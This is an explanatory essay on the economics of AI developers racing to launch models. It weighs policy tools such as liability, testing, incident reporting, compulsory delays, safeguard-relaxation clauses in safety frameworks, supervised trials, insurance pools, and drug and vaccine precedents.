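Some harms would be too large for any company to pay for. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company risked a catastrophe. These damages would reflect the harm that might have happened.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of causing an accident with harm of 50, which its developer could pay for, and a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe with harm of 10,000, after which no damages could be collected. The expected harm from the catastrophe is 10. Adding 100 to the damages for the accident, which has a 10% chance of happening, raises the developer's expected payment by the same 10 without waiting for a catastrophe.

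This would strengthen the first-mover penalty if a leader's accident taught followers how to avoid one. But American courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so legislators or judges would have to change that rule. The Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. They are twice the compensation in the example, but a catastrophe ten times as large would require them to be 20 times the compensation. The method also fails if the dangerous model causes no smaller accident first.

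### Making it less valuable to be first

A government can instead reduce k. In the example, both firms wait if k falls from 0.8 to 0.6. Choi and colleagues suggest supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they give customers a cheaper alternative to the leader's product. They also suggest giving academic researchers more computing power and data, so that firms do not all build on similar technology.

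Open weights could work against that second aim, because many firms might adapt the same free model. A free alternative weakens the leader's hold on its customers, but nobody can recall the weights if the model turns out to be dangerous.

Easier switching avoids this problem. An AI assistant that has learned a customer's habits is hard to replace, so a rule that let customers take their history and settings to a rival would weaken the first firm's advantage without anyone having to release a model. The EU's Data Act already requires cloud providers to help customers move, and from January 2027 it bans charges for switching. The Act does not make a new assistant understand a customer as well as the old one did. Customers' data also accounts for only part of k, since the leader may have used its early income to build a better model.

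### Better testing before launch

Better tests make waiting more worthwhile, but they may not stop a race. In the example, raising β from 0.75 to 0.9 increases each firm's payoff when both wait from 0.069 to 0.143, so a firm that expects its rival to wait will wait too. But a firm that expects its rival to launch still gets 0.10 by launching and only 0.08 by following, so both may launch.

Even perfect tests would leave this second outcome in place, because a follower already learns from the leader's launch whether its own product is safe. Adding a little liability removes that outcome. With β at 0.9 and L at 1.1, following is worth 0.08 and launching together is worth only 0.07, so both firms wait.

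In the wider range of cases that Choi and colleagues studied, better testing could raise or lower the likelihood of a race to the bottom, and the same was true of too little entry. A regulator that only improves tests should therefore not assume that fewer firms will launch early.

Outside testing is becoming more common. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, under agreed procedures for publishing what they find. Amodei wants a law to require such evaluators at every frontier developer, and notes that a White House accord calls for similar steps. Parekh reports that the proposed law would also let government agencies or licensed testers block a launch or a training run. That power would matter most when both firms expect a race, because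 each could wait knowing that its rival had to pass the same test.

### Who gets to see the incident reports?

Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law that sets a 72-hour limit and is due to take effect in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to regulators.

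These laws help followers less than they might seem to. California keeps individual reports confidential and publishes only anonymous summaries. Its definition of an incident is also narrow. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, so a developer may not have to report a break-in that hurt nobody.

Publishing more would let followers avoid the leader's mistakes, which makes the second launch safer. But the prospect of those reports would also raise V2 and encourage firms to wait, as drug companies seem to have done when rivals had to publish trial results. A regulator that wanted safer products without longer waits could share details of a failure immediately with firms already on the market, and later with firms that had not launched. The delay would be hard to justify if it allowed a second firm to cause the same injury.

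### Compulsory delay

The most direct way to stop a race is to forbid early launches. In the example with L = 1, a ban on launching in the first period would reduce each firm's payoff from 0.10 to 0.069 if tests detect 75% of unsafe products, but raise it to 0.143 if they detect 90%. The firms gain from the ban only if tests detect more than about 82%, because a delay without good tests would mostly postpone the same risk.

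Amodei's best-known proposal would delay development, not launches. After training a significantly more powerful model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, during which its employees can still use the new model for safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the 14-day version as a sign of the pressure AI companies are under to keep pace. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time.

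Whether such a rule penalises the first mover depends on how it defines "more powerful". If it compares each model with the same company's previous one, every company waits and the leader keeps its lead. If it compares each model with the best model any company has, only the first company to reach a new level has to wait. A 60-day wait would then use up about two-thirds of a three-month lead. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Anthropic's commitment, which covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Read literally, the commitment would not apply to a model that only caught up with a rival's.

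The rule would let a company sell a model that it could not yet use for its own research. Unless the law also restricted customers, they could use the model to develop AI before the company could. That would give the company a reason to delay the launch as well.

The waits may delay progress less than expected. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the proposal to a recent model of how quickly AI might improve itself. In that model, a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, and a 14-day wait postpones it by 37 days. Research slows only a little because the company can keep using its previous AI model, which is almost as good. Amodei had hoped that slowing down would gain a year or two. The estimates depend on a speculative model of future research, but even if they are wrong, banning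 the use of the newest AI model has little effect if the second newest is nearly as useful.

Häggström considers 14 days far too short and wants development to stop. Others object to the whole plan. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Amodei has also proposed a stricter rule. Ortutay reported that it would block developers from training or deploying models that reach set capability levels unless the models' safety and security had improved to match.

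### When a rival's release lowers the standard

Some companies' safety policies let them relax their safeguards after a rival releases a dangerous model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if another developer releases a model with similarly dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", and share information to support that claim.

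The reasoning is that if criminals can already learn how to carry out an attack from a rival's model, a safeguard that refuses to explain it prevents little harm and still loses OpenAI customers. But the clause also rewards going second. Suppose launching first is worth 100 and launching second is worth 110, as in the earlier waiting game, and a rival's release would let the follower drop safeguards that reduce its payoff by 10. Launching second is then worth 120, and the expected delay before either firm launches doubles from six months to a year.

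The follower gains most when the leader is careless, because a leader with good safeguards would not trigger the clause. If several companies have such clauses, one careless release could lower the standard for all of them. They would still have to be more protective than the careless firm, but that does not limit the drop much if the firm has almost no safeguards.

This text dates from April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, because it no longer fit the systems the company was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI still used the framework when it assessed Astra two weeks later.

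Anthropic had a similar clause in the 2024 and 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, on the grounds that this would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. After Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, Time magazine reported that it now promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. A company in second place would have no such duty, so this too is a penalty for being first, though it applies more to development than to launches.

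A better clause would let a company drop a safeguard that a rival's release had made useless, but not one that was merely expensive. The clause could also have an outside evaluator decide whether a safeguard had become useless, since the company would profit from dropping it.

### What could go wrong with a stronger penalty

A stronger penalty may change who launches first without delaying the launch. In an earlier example, a startup with assets of 100 would launch a product with a 10% chance of causing harm of 1,000. Raising damages from 1,000 to 2,000 would not affect the startup.

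Compulsory insurance addresses this. An insurer that knew the risk would charge the startup at least 100, and the startup would then expect to lose 55 by launching, the same as a company that could pay for the harm. California already requires companies testing driverless cars to show that they can pay $5 million in damages. But nobody has good data on a new product. If the insurer thought the chance of harm was only 2%, it might charge 20, and the startup would still launch. Insurers may also refuse to cover the risk. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

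Higher penalties also give firms more reason to hide failures. Suppose a failure costs a company 50 if it reports it, and there is a 30% chance that somebody will discover a failure it conceals. The extra fine for concealment has to be at least 117 for reporting to be no more expensive, on average, than concealing. If punitive damages raise the cost of the failure to 150, the fine has to be at least 350. California's limit of $1 million is very small compared with what a frontier developer could lose from a scandal.

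A regulator can reduce this problem by treating the failure and the concealment separately. American pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to a confidential safety programme can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. A regulator could give AI companies similar protection for near misses. Whistleblower rules and evaluators inside the company would also help by raising the chance of discovery. If that chance is 60%, the fine in the first example falls from 117 to 33.

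Delay also hurts the people who would have used the product. Choi and colleagues cite Joshua Gans's finding that whether to wait depends on how people learn about the harm and whether they can reverse it. The case for a long delay is weak for a chatbot that gives bad advice, since its developer can correct it and learns most from real use, but much stronger for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A single penalty for all AI products would delay many of the first kind to stop a few of the second. Heavy liability can also drive firms away altogether, as it did suppliers of materials for medical implants.

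The rules also do not reach some developers. EU product law applies to anything sold in the EU, wherever the developer is based, and an importer may be liable if the manufacturer is outside the EU. But the directive exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product is liable for the product, so the law still covers many ordinary uses, but not misuse by a criminal who downloads the model.

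Foreign competition limits how long one country can make its firms wait. According to Ortutay, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The four-month delay that Gould and Bostock estimate would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead if Chinese developers did not slow down. This risk is a reason to prefer short delays for a few dangerous capabilities, and to seek agreements. The US and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, through which each side could at least learn about the other's failures.

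A stronger penalty can also leave everyone waiting for evidence that nobody will provide. If tests cannot show whether a product is safe, somebody has to try it on real users, which the penalty discourages. Keeping models private for longer would also give companies more time to develop them where rivals cannot see. So a government that strengthens the penalty for careless launches has good reason to make careful launches easier.

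### A supervised first launch

In a supervised launch, one firm offers its product to a limited number of people while outsiders watch for harm. Suppose one firm in the example with L = 1 tries its product on a tenth of the market. It has a 40% chance of earning 0.1 and a 60% chance of losing 0.1, so it expects to lose 0.02. Both firms see the result, and if the product is safe, they launch together and split the market.

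The firm that ran the trial expects to earn 0.18 in total and the other 0.20. Both do much better than the 0.10 they would get by racing or the 0.069 they would get by waiting. A subsidy of 0.02 for the firm that ran the trial, or a market share of 52.5% afterwards, would make up the difference between them. An unsafe product also does only a tenth of the harm in its first period.

The firms might not choose to run a trial first on their own. If each expects the other to launch fully, both still race, so a regulator would have to require the trial. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, whom Choi and colleagues cite, recommend such a policy, with separate rules for experiments and public release. They found that a tax on expected harm works less well because regulators cannot see how dangerous developers believe their products to be.

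The example optimistically assumes that a small trial reveals as much as a full launch. If a fault seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance would require about 30,000 users. Trials are also poor at detecting deliberate misuse, because a company that vets its first users will exclude the criminals it is worried about. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview could show how defenders would use the model, but it revealed much less about attackers.

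Some regulators already run programmes of this kind, called sandboxes. The EU's AI Act provides for sandboxes in which companies that follow the regulator's guidance in good faith avoid administrative fines, though they remain liable to anyone they injure. Britain's financial regulator has run one since 2016. Cornelli and colleagues found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering it, which suggests that supervision can help a new company as well as restrain it. The study measured investment, so it doesn't show whether customers were safer.

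Sharing test results makes waiting together more valuable, so it could make some trials unnecessary. But as with better tests, both firms could still launch when k is 0.8. Outside evaluators could make sharing easier. METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an evaluator in that position could warn one company about a type of fault it had found at another without revealing how either model works. The companies would have to agree to this in advance.

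Insurance can also encourage a first launch if firms pool the risk. American nuclear power companies must buy $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every company pays towards the rest, up to a fixed amount per reactor, and the law limits their total liability to roughly $16 billion. Congress created an early version of this system in 1957 because companies were unwilling to build reactors without it. An AI pool would make followers pay part of the leader's losses, which raises V1 and lowers V2. It would also give every company a reason to monitor the others. But a careless company would pay only part of the cost of its mistakes, so the pool would need to charge riskier members more or refuse to admit them.

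### Vouchers for drug pioneers

A priority review voucher rewards a company for developing a drug that would otherwise earn too little. Congress created the first programme in 2007 for neglected tropical diseases, and later added others for rare childhood diseases and for medicines against biological and other threats. A company that wins approval for a qualifying drug receives a voucher that cuts the target review time for any other drug from ten months to about six. It can use the voucher or sell it. Prices have ranged from about $67 million to $350 million.

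The voucher goes only to drugs whose active ingredient the FDA has not approved before, so it directly rewards the company that goes first and gives nothing to one that copies the drug. But the evidence that it led to more drugs is weak. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed the few existing studies, which had found little or no effect on drug development. All seven companies it interviewed said that vouchers had influenced their decisions, though only one called them pivotal. A study of the programme for childhood diseases found that no more drugs entered trials, but that drugs moved from phase 1 to phase 2 more often.

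Some rewards went to drugs that already existed. Novartis received the first voucher in 2009 for Coartem, a malaria drug that patients in other countries had been taking for years. Companies also could not rely on the programmes to last. The programme for childhood diseases partly lapsed in December 2024, and Congress did not renew it until early 2026.

AI developers in the US don't have to queue for approval, so a place at the front of the queue would be worthless to them. If Congress made testing compulsory, a voucher for faster tests would have some value, but it would rush the testing of another model that might be more dangerous. A government could avoid this by paying cash for a successful trial or promising to buy the product. It would also have to pay only for trials that would not have happened anyway, which the drug programmes often failed to do.

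### Compensation for vaccine injuries

In the early 1980s, American parents sued vaccine makers over injuries they blamed on the whooping-cough vaccine. Prices rose sharply, and by the end of 1984 only one American company still made the vaccine. Congress responded in 1986 with the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program. A tax on each dose, 75 cents for every disease it prevents, pays for the program. People who believe a covered vaccine injured them must apply to a special court before they can sue the manufacturer, but they do not have to prove to that court that anyone was careless.

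The programme kept companies in the market, although the US still had shortages of several vaccines around 2001. It has paid more than $5 billion since 1988, but often slowly. Congress wanted decisions within 240 days, but the GAO found in 2014 that most claims since 1999 had taken several years. The $250,000 limit on payments for pain and suffering has not changed since 1986, so inflation has removed more than half its value.

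A separate programme for emergency products, including COVID-19 vaccines, shows how much a programme's design matters. It gives companies broad protection from lawsuits but sets a stricter standard of proof for injured people and a one-year deadline for claims. By 2025 it had compensated only a few dozen of the roughly 14,000 people who had filed COVID-related claims. A programme like this lowers the penalty for going first mainly by leaving injured people to bear their own losses.

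Vaccines also suit a compensation fund better than AI does. Regulators approve each vaccine before anyone receives it, and doctors have a list of injuries it is known to cause. The harm from an AI model might be a stolen bank balance, a hacked hospital or a suicide, and it could be hard to establish which model was responsible. An AI fund could begin by covering users in a supervised trial, whose injuries would be easier to trace. Because a flat tax charges careful and careless companies the same amount, the fund should charge each company according to its risk, and recover what it paid out from any company that concealed what it knew.
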